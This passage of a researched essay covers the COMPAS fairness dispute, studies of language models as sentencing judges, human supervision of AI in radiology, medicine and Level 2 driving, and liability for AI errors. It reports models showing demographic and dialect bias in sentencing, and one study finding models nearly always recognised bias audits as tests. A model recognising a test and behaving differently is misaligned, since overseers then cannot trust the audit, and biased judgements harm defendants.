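In 2016 ProPublica compared COMPAS scores in Broward County with later arrests. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes its best-known finding, that the software wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals "at almost twice the rate of white defendants". ProPublica also found that only one in five of the people flagged by COMPAS as likely to commit another violent crime did so. In Lin and colleagues' sample of the Broward data, only about one defendant in nine had a new arrest for violence, so the people COMPAS flagged were still at higher risk than the average defendant.

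Northpointe, now called Equivant, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test of fairness. It argued that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates, so a score meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race.

ProPublica had measured the share of people who did not reoffend whom COMPAS had flagged, while Northpointe measured the share of flagged people who reoffended. A tool can perform equally well for both races on Northpointe's measure and very differently for them on ProPublica's.

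Suppose that a share p of a group reoffends, and that a tool misses a share FNR of those reoffenders (the false negative rate). The tool then correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group. If PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong flags for every right one. Multiplying the two gives the share of the whole group that the tool wrongly flags. Dividing by 1 − p, the share who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

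FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups, their false positive rates can differ only if p differs. The table applies the formula to two invented groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 325 | 260 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 217 | 173 |
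| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool correctly flags more people in that group. Because 40% of the flags in each group are wrong, it also wrongly flags more people in group A. Group A has fewer people who will not reoffend, 500 compared with 600 in group B. Someone in group A who will not reoffend is therefore about one and a half times as likely to be flagged as someone in group B who will not reoffend, even though the tool is equally reliable for both groups by Northpointe's standard.

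Alexandra Chouldechova derived this formula in response to the dispute. Sendhil Mullainathan, Manish Raghavan and Jon Kleinberg, who led the New York study, proved a similar result for risk scores. The conflict disappears if the two groups have equal base rates, because the formula then gives them the same false positive rate. It also disappears if the tool predicts perfectly, because it then flags nobody wrongly. Neither was true in Broward County, where the records showed a higher rearrest rate for Black defendants.

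The formula doesn't explain every racial gap, because a tool may also predict less accurately for one group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 11 studies which found that bail tools generally predicted about as well for different racial and ethnic groups, although three studies reported worse predictions for defendants of colour. Such studies less often report whether false positive rates are equal across groups, which is what ProPublica examined.

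### Which kind of fairness should give way

Equalizing false positive rates can make a tool worse in other ways. In the invented example, suppose the tool brought group A's rate down to 29% while still missing 35% of reoffenders. A flag would then be right 69% of the time in group A and 60% in group B, so a judge who treated all flags alike would be treating different risks as equal. If the false positive rates stayed equal and flags had to be right 60% of the time in both groups, the tool would have to miss 57% of group A's reoffenders.

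Some people would accept unequal false positive rates so that a score means the same thing for everyone. Otherwise a judge would need to know a defendant's race to interpret the score. They also point out that a group's false positive rate can fall without the tool treating anyone better. If the police start arresting many people from group A who pose almost no risk, the tool will rate most of them low-risk, and the group's false positive rate will fall.

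Others give priority to the person who would not have reoffended. He may lose his liberty because of a wrong flag, and they argue that his chance of getting one shouldn't depend on his race, even if flags are equally reliable across groups on average. Singh and Castillo built their alternative to RisCanvi on this principle, and cut the gap in false positive rates to half a percentage point with almost no loss of overall accuracy. But the formula implies that if the groups' base rates differed, flags must have been somewhat more reliable for one group than for another.

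*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) challenges the base rate used in fairness assessments, in arguing that fairness requires less sacrifice than people suppose. If arrests exaggerate the difference in crime between two groups, as in the example of the two districts, a score that reflects the same likelihood of arrest in both groups doesn't reflect the same likelihood of crime. This weakens Northpointe's reply, but it also makes ProPublica's error rates uncertain, because they come from the same records.

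It may be more practical to base the decision on what happens to people with high scores. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that COMPAS began as a way to help probation officers choose treatment. A false positive that sends someone on a course does far less harm than one that adds a year in prison. That is a good reason to give false positives more weight when a score can lengthen confinement, and missed cases more weight when a score gives people access to help. Weighing errors this way doesn't remove the conflict, but it lets a court explain its choice before adopting a tool.

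### Language models in the judge's place

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) asked the language model GPT-4o to decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had considered in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges responded to sympathy and not to precedent. Changing the instructions did not make GPT-4o decide more like the judges.

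In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described a later experiment about which jurisdiction's law should apply to a case. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that AI models applied the rules consistently and without error, while judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes. Posner suggested that this strictness might be a weakness, noting that law students also apply rules rigidly and asking whether anyone would want them as judges. His doubt matters even more for sentencing, where judges have wide discretion and sympathy can be a legitimate reason for leniency.

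*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences given by GPT, Gemini and Claude with those given by 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study uses that average as a benchmark for accuracy but acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence.

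This benchmark favours any program that gives a similar middling answer every time. Suppose five judges choose sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8 years, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always chose 10 years would differ by only two, so it would count as more accurate than the judges even though it was always two years harsher than their average.

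A model that is consistent on one set of facts may still respond to details that shouldn't matter. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) changed one such detail at a time in 1,100 Chinese court documents, for example the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial online. Sixteen models sentenced the altered cases. Even at the setting that minimises randomness, changing a detail altered the result in more than 15% of documents on average, and 14 of the 15 models tested at that setting showed significant bias. When sex or household registration affected the result, the models were generally more lenient to women and harsher on people from rural areas. Earlier research had found both patterns in human decisions.

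The 16 models imitated Chinese judges poorly, giving sentences that differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months. The more accurate models were also more biased, perhaps because they had learned the judges' prejudices too. Most of the models were small or medium-sized, and the best current models may do better, but the newer models in the study were not noticeably fairer than the older ones.

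A defendant's dialect can also affect a model's decisions. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), models generally chose conviction and the death penalty more often for speakers of African American English than for speakers of standard American English. Those models are now old, but newer ones still respond to dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that 14 of 19 models rated texts in African American English as less credible, although many individual comparisons were not statistically significant. The study didn't cover sentencing, but a model that a court used to assess written statements could show the same bias.

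*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models on short case descriptions. They were less prone than people to the halo effect, in which one good quality influences the judgement of everything else about a person, but more prone to see someone as morally better merely for being a victim. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in controversial criminal cases. The political views he assigned to a juror in the instructions strongly affected how severe its verdict was.

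A court might check a model for bias by giving it the same case twice and changing only the defendant's name. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, ran this kind of test on five models with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant demographic difference after correction for multiple comparisons. However, the models nearly always identified obvious tests as tests, and the order of the candidates affected the results as much as any demographic difference did. Finding no bias by swapping names would therefore be weak evidence about real case files, which also contain the defendant's own words, address and work history.

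## Whether human supervisors catch the machine's errors

Hospitals, carmakers and courts usually put a person in charge of an AI system that might be wrong. That person often misses the system's errors and sometimes replaces a correct output with a wrong one. In experiments, people using AI do better on average than people working alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. When the AI is more accurate than the person, adding a supervisor tends to make the results worse.

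### What a supervisor has to do

A supervisor improves accuracy only by correcting wrong outputs. She has to notice the error, which is hard when the output looks plausible and nearly all the others were correct. She then needs enough time and information to fix it. A radiologist can look at the image again, whereas a judge who sees a risk score without its formula can check little beyond the facts used to calculate it. People who call for human oversight tend to forget that the supervisor also has to leave correct outputs alone.

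Automation bias makes it harder to notice errors. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which explained the bias as a problem of attention. On their account, busy people save their attention for whatever seems to need it, so they watch a system less closely when it is usually right. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, also describes the opposite failing, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject a machine's output.

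### When checking lowers accuracy

Suppose a system is right in 98% of 10,000 cases, so it makes 200 errors. Its supervisor catches and corrects 60% of the errors but wrongly overrules 2% of the correct outputs. She fixes 120 cases and spoils 196, which brings accuracy down to about 97.2%. In general:

final accuracy = a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c

Here a is the system's accuracy, w is the share of correct outputs that the supervisor overrules, and c is the share of errors that she corrects. The table changes one of these at a time.

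| | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 120 | 196 | 97.2% |
| She catches 90% of errors | 180 | 196 | 97.8% |
| She overrules only 1% of correct outputs | 120 | 98 | 98.2% |
| The system is right in only 90% of cases | 600 | 180 | 94.2% |

Wrongly overruling the system does so much damage because its correct outputs outnumber its errors by 49 to one. The supervisor would do more good than harm if she overruled fewer than about 1.2% of the correct outputs. Teaching her to spot more errors would help much less, since even if she caught all 200, she would fix only four more cases than she spoiled. With the same habits, she would be a net help if the system were right less than about 96.8% of the time, and the weaker the system, the more she would help.

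This sum treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. If she fixes missed cancers but introduces unnecessary recalls, fixing 120 errors may well be worth introducing 196. She reduces total harm if the average error she fixes is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as the average error she introduces.

An accuracy of 98% is realistic for some tasks. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which software for diagnosing lung disease from tissue samples was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. Pathologists did worse with the software than without it in 32 observations, and in 12 of those they had adopted its error. They did better with it more often than they did worse. But this compares pathologists using the software with pathologists working alone. To decide whether the software needs a supervisor,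 a hospital has to compare pathologists using the software with the software alone.

### Doctors given wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

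The study didn't use an actual AI product, and the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong. An error rate of 30% is far higher than anyone would accept in a clinic, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how many AI errors radiologists miss in ordinary work. Rarer errors might be even harder to catch, because radiologists would have less reason to stay alert.

Experience gave more protection in a small study of brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without software, but in only 7 of 30 when software marked harmless features on the same scans as aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel). Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. Thirty readings per group are too few to conclude that experts are immune, especially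 given Dratsch's result.

Training people to use AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

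If the doctors given faulty advice did as well as the others on the three sound cases, they must have scored only about 62% on the three faulty ones, a bigger drop than the average shows. Only around 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy well below its level without AI.

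Chanda and colleagues published enough detail to repeat the supervision calculation with real doctors. In their study, 46 dermatology doctors answered multiple-choice questions, then saw the answers from CORA, a language model that cites its sources, and could change their own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). If we treat the doctors as CORA's supervisors, they avoided 31 of its 92 errors (34%) but gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 cases it got right (10%).

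The doctors did better with CORA's help, but their input would not have improved CORA's answers. The questions came from public collections that the model might have seen in training, so it may do worse in a clinic. A doctor with a real patient also has information that no multiple-choice question includes.

The citations had a mixed effect. When CORA was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors switched to its answer in 77% of cases if they thought a citation supported it, and in 34% if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases without a citation supporting CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 with one. The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, and questions where a wrong answer seems well supported may be harder. Even so, a citation can make an error more convincing to a busy doctor who only glances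 at the source.

### Whether doctors lose their skill

A supervisor has to stay good at a job that the machine now partly does. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2025 Polish study of 19 endoscopists who used software that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Before they had the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. After they had grown used to it, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it.

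The study compared 1,443 examinations done without AI across two periods. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the endoscopists may have been busier in the second. Without a similar group that never used the software, we can't tell how much of the fall came from lost skill.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

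| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced group performed about as well after using AI as before. But these doctors were still learning, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill. The experienced group found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. Their results are also uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk but not yet an established effect, and hospitals should measure it.

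### Drivers who supervise their cars

The driver of a Level 2 car supervises under worse conditions than a doctor. The car may not detect that it is about to make a mistake, so it may give no warning, and the driver then has seconds to respond. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two month-long studies, run with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, of how well drivers pay attention.

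In the first, 29 volunteers spent a month driving a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed on highways. They ate, groomed themselves and used their phones more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. The researchers split them into three groups because Volvo updated the software during the study. Two groups became more distracted over the month, and the third was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* also describes earlier research on the same system, in which drivers after a month were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

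The second study examined whether a car can make its driver pay attention. Fourteen people drove a Tesla for a total of about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. It issued 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles, and roughly half of them came when the driver had a hand on the wheel. From the first week to the fourth, initial warnings per mile rose 26%, while cases in which the driver ignored a warning long enough to trigger a stronger one fell 64%.

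The drivers had learned to answer the reminders in time, but they also looked away from the road more often around each one. David Harkey of IIHS says that if you train people to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do exactly that. The reminders changed what drivers did, but they rewarded nudging the wheel rather than watching the road.

Drivers responded to a reminder within about three seconds on average, during which a car at 65 mph travels nearly 90 metres. Taking back control involves more than nudging the wheel, because a driver who has been reading a message also has to look up, work out what is wrong and choose between steering and braking. At Level 2, unlike Level 3, the driver may have no time to do this.

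Cameras that watch the driver's face can detect more than a sensor in the steering wheel can, but carmakers used them inconsistently in 2024. IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 systems, and Cars.com reports that none earned the top rating and 11 got the lowest. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* notes that BMW's system did not react when testers covered the driver's face or the camera, and that Mercedes-Benz's had no driver-monitoring camera. Ford's system did much better on this test but did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else.

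Another approach is to give the driver something to do. Some systems stay on when the driver makes small steering corrections. In a survey described in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, people with such cars were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Their answers may differ from what they do on a long drive.

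There is little evidence in crash data that drivers using Level 2 systems (partial automation) are safer than drivers with simpler aids. GM Authority (2024) reports on IIHS research in which collision warnings and automatic braking reduced insurance claims, but adding partial automation brought no further measurable benefit. Driver inattention may have cancelled out a real gain from the automation, or the automation may not have improved safety at all.

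### Prosecutors and judges

Shanghai's 206 System uses more than 50 facts about a case to recommend a sentence to prosecutors. In *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, Wu and Lin found from fieldwork and data from the city's prosecution service that a prosecutor who sees the recommended number first has great difficulty departing from it, even if the facts might justify a different sentence. This is anchoring, the pull of a first number on a later estimate. Their summary includes no measure of its strength.

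Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with the system's help and 65.6% of those made without it. The recommendations may have been better, or judges may have agreed more often because they also have access to the system and had seen the same prediction. Prosecutors sometimes show the prediction to defendants in plea negotiations too. A sentence can then look as if three people had checked it, when the same prediction influenced them all. Defence lawyers, who have the strongest motive to find an error, have no access to the system and often don't know that anyone has used it.

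American judges seem more willing than the Chinese prosecutors to rely on their own judgment, as the randomised bail trial and Virginia's lighter sentences for young offenders suggest. The prosecutors may defer more because their system recommends a specific sentence, and copying a sentence is easier than interpreting a risk score. Differences between the two legal systems could explain the prosecutors' greater deference equally well.

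Supervision is hardest to evaluate in criminal sentencing. Without a known correct sentence, nobody can work out how often judges who overrule the system correct an error and how often they introduce one.

### When people and machines do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

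Whether combining people with AI helps depends mainly on which is more accurate alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments on two tasks, in which the AI was equally accurate on both.

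| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also know when to trust themselves over the machine. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, would also struggle to tell which of the AI's answers to reject. If that is right, supervision will become less useful as AI systems improve, unless the supervisors have information that the systems lack.

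This carries over only partly to hospitals and courts, because many of the participants were students or people recruited online, results varied enormously between experiments, and most of the AI is now old. The standard is also demanding, since an organisation can pick the better of the two only if it already knows which one is better.

Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference on average. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) think this is partly because most participants never found out whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers in Vaccaro's analysis included conditions with this feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both, the pair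 tended to do better than either alone, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no gain. No experiment varied the feedback, so something else about those studies might explain the difference.

If feedback matters, supervisors in all three fields get too little of it in time to be useful. Radiologists and judges often learn of their mistakes late or never. Drivers learn immediately when they miss a serious error, but by then they may have crashed.

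### Judging before seeing the answer

One remedy for anchoring is to have the person decide before seeing the machine's answer. Wu and Lin recommend this for judges, and the safety net in Germany's PRAIM study works the same way. The person's first judgement is then independent, but they still do the whole job, so this saves little time.

Having doctors answer before they see the machine's answer doesn't guarantee a good final decision either. The doctors in Chanda's study all did this, but they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA wrongly disagreed with, and they kept a wrong answer in 61 of 171 cases where CORA was right.

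*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who saw the model's opinion before giving their own with doctors who saw it afterwards. The study used a version of GPT-4 built to discuss a case with the doctor, partly in response to *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which found that doctors using a model did worse than the model alone. Among the 70 American doctors who took part, those who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the model's opinion first did 8.9 points better.

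Doctors without the model scored 75%, and the model alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract). Because the model was good and the researchers planted no errors, deferring to it usually helped. In a trial with faulty advice, doctors might well do better by deciding before they see it. When doctors pasted in their own answers, the model's supposedly independent analysis also seemed to echo them, which makes it less useful as a second opinion.

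### Dividing the cases

An organisation can give some cases to the machine and others to people, instead of having a person check everything. Autonomous mammogram triage does this, and so does a driverless car that asks a remote assistant for advice. No one can then wrongly overrule the machine on its share of the cases, and people can spend their time where they are more useful. Only three of Vaccaro's experiments split a task in advance. On average, the combination did better in these than the person or the machine alone, but with so few experiments the difference could easily be due to chance.

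The weakness of having a machine refer only uncertain cases to people is that nobody checks the rest for errors. For example, a self-driving car that misinterprets a scene with high confidence won't alert a human supervisor.

Splitting cases between AI and people can also change how people judge the cases they get. If radiologists read only the suspicious scans, they see cancer much more often than in ordinary screening. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may then unconsciously change how suspicious a scan has to look before they flag it. A programme that splits its cases therefore needs to measure its radiologists' accuracy again afterwards.

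### Warnings, planted errors and audits

Warnings based on other AI models' ratings can help supervisors see where to look for errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 doctors who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three with planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light warning based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The warning works only if the other models don't share ChatGPT's mistakes, and they may spot planted errors more easily than the errors ChatGPT makes by itself.

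A hospital could plant errors too, to find out how many its staff catch. If a radiologist catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her true rate probably lies between about 46% and 72%. This estimate is rough, but it is better than assuming she catches everything. Knowing that some errors are deliberate might keep her more alert, but it might also make her overrule more correct outputs, so the hospital has to count those as well. It must also remove each planted error before it affects a patient. Drivers couldn't be tested safely this way in traffic.

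The most radical design replaces case-by-case review with an audit of a sample. In the original example of 10,000 cases, two careful experts might check 1,000 chosen at random. They would expect to find about 20 errors, and finding 40 would be a strong sign that the system had got worse. If they found 20 and corrected only those, about 180 would remain, compared with the 276 left by the supervisor who looked at every case, including the errors she introduced.

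An audit works best for decisions that can still be reversed and whose correct answer can be established, such as a scan that a doctor can read again next week. It is poorly suited to sentencing, where decisions are hard to reverse and the correct answer is hard to establish. The law may also require a person to consider each case, even when the calculations support using an audit.

### Reasons to keep a weak supervisor

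The best argument for keeping a supervisor who lowers average accuracy is that the system may get worse. A new scanner or a faulty software update could cut its accuracy from 98% to 90% overnight, and the same supervisor would then raise accuracy by more than four points. In the example, keeping her adds 76 errors in every 10,000 cases while the system works normally. An audit might detect the same fault while adding fewer errors, but only after the fault had affected some people.

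A radiologist may also catch the errors that matter most. Even if she misses subtle mistakes, she will probably notice that the software has cleared the wrong patient's scan. She can also learn things the system never received as input, such as a new symptom that a patient mentions. A hospital could keep these benefits and avoid most of the drawbacks of letting her overrule the machine by requiring her to give a reason, or by sending her disagreements to a second person, as screening programmes do with a consensus conference.

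In court, human review has value beyond accuracy. A defendant can argue with a judge, who has to listen and may decide that mercy is right even though the score is correct. That value is lost if the judge or prosecutor copies the score without considering the case.

Level 2 driving is different because the car can't drive safely without a human supervisor, so the choice is between making the driver pay attention and doing without the automation. The automation has no measurable safety benefit, so a driver whose attention tends to wander loses little by leaving it off.

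Keeping a weak supervisor is risky because everyone else relies on her. A hospital that believes its radiologists catch the software's errors may see less need to test the software, and a carmaker may release a feature it would otherwise have held back. Before counting a supervisor as a safeguard, an organisation should know roughly how many errors she catches and how many she adds.

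## Who answers for a missed cancer, a crash or an unjust sentence

A person who supervises an AI system may miss many of its errors, but the law usually holds that person responsible for them. After a missed cancer or a crash, a hospital or a company may also have to pay if the injured person can prove their case. Someone given an unjust sentence can rarely claim damages and usually has to appeal instead.

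### A missed cancer

Suppose a radiologist using an AI program clears a woman's mammogram, and 14 months later doctors find a large tumour in the same place. She could bring a claim against the radiologist, the hospital or the company that made the program, and would have to prove something different in each case.

To win against the radiologist, a patient whose cancer was missed has to show negligence. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) that American and German courts require much the same proof: the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused the injury. Nobody will dispute the duty, but it is harder to show that the radiologist fell short, because competent radiologists also miss cancers. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist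 Leonard Berlin on how difficult it is to convince a jury that a competent radiologist could miss a tumour that everyone can see once it has been pointed out.

Even a clearly negligent miss may not lead to compensation. Many courts ask whether earlier treatment would probably have prevented the harm. Suppose the woman had a 40% chance of survival on the day of the scan and has a 25% chance now. She would probably have died either way, so in some countries, including England, her claim for the lost chance fails.

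The hospital usually answers for the negligence of the doctors it employs. It also has its own duties, such as choosing a program that suits its patients and scanners, and acting on known faults. If the hospital set the program's cut-off wrongly, the woman may have a claim even though the radiologist did nothing wrong. But she has to find out about the setting first, and the hospital holds the records.

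A patient who brings a product liability claim against the maker has to prove that the program was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the maker was careless. One missed cancer doesn't prove a defect, because a program that finds 80% of cancers will miss one in five even when it works as its maker promised. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland, notes that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable. Radiologists disagree about who should be liable. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm from an AI system's output, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

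### Blame for following the program or ignoring it

A patient's lawyer can blame a radiologist for accepting a wrong all-clear from AI instead of using her own judgement, or for dismissing an alert that turns out to be right. Some hospitals store AI findings permanently with the images, so a dismissed alert may still be on file. The radiologists in Germany's PRAIM study dismissed 1,156 alerts, and each could become evidence if the patient later develops cancer.

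To test how jurors might react, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). Each participant received one of five versions of the case, with different information about AI. The table shows four of the results for the brain bleed.

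| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and a known share of its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Each figure is based on only about 130 people, which is enough to show that a disregarded alert counts against the radiologist. But the gap between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance, so it isn't clear that she gains any protection when the program makes the same mistake.

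Bernstein thinks the error rates made participants more lenient because people otherwise tend to assume that AI gets everything right. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that error rates also helped radiologists who had disagreed with the AI. A radiologist could cite PRAIM, in which about four in five of the alerts that radiologists accepted turned out to be false alarms.

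A follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, used the same hypothetical case, according to Penn State, but changed how the radiologist worked. The 282 participants blamed the radiologist less if he had read the scan twice, once without the AI and once with it, than if he had read it only with the AI. None of the participants in these experiments sat through a trial or had to agree on a verdict with other jurors, so real verdicts may differ.

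Legal scholars had worried more that courts would punish doctors for following AI recommendations that departed from standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on 2,000 American adults, and Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants, including German doctors. In the later version, participants read about a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice before giving a cancer patient a dose of chemotherapy that harmed her. They then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

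| AI's advice and the doctor's response | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups judged a doctor most harshly for rejecting standard advice. They rated accepting unusual advice about as reasonable as rejecting it, although the researchers' test would have counted a difference of almost half a standard deviation as none. The German doctors' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries. The analysis included only 248 doctors, all from four academic hospitals.

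A doctor who worries about lawsuits therefore has a reason to agree with the program whenever it recommends the usual course. That helps patients when the program is right, but it could also worsen automation bias.

### When no doctor reads the scan

If software clears a mammogram by itself and misses a tumour, the woman has no radiologist to sue. She has to claim against the software's maker, or against the hospital or screening programme that decided to use it this way. She might show that the software performed worse than its maker claimed, or that the hospital or programme used it on the wrong patients. For example, a clinic that let Vara's software clear a woman with a lump would be going beyond its certificate.

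Some makers accept responsibility in advance. Digital Diagnostics, which sells the eye-disease program LumineticsCore, says it takes responsibility for the program's diagnoses and carries insurance for them. This is sensible because the maker knows the program best and can spread the cost of errors over all its customers. But such a promise normally covers only proper use. If a clinic takes blurred photographs, or a patient never goes to the specialist, the maker may refuse to pay. Before relying on the promise, a hospital should check these exclusions and whether the maker could afford a large claim.

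### The EU's new rules for software

Patients in the European Union should soon find it easier to claim against makers of AI systems. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies first market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Products already on the market before that date stay under the old rules.

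The directive defines software as a product. Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, notes that this includes AI systems and software that customers use as an online service. A company's free chatbot counts too, because the directive covers products that businesses supply free of charge. It exempts open-source software that people develop and share outside any business.

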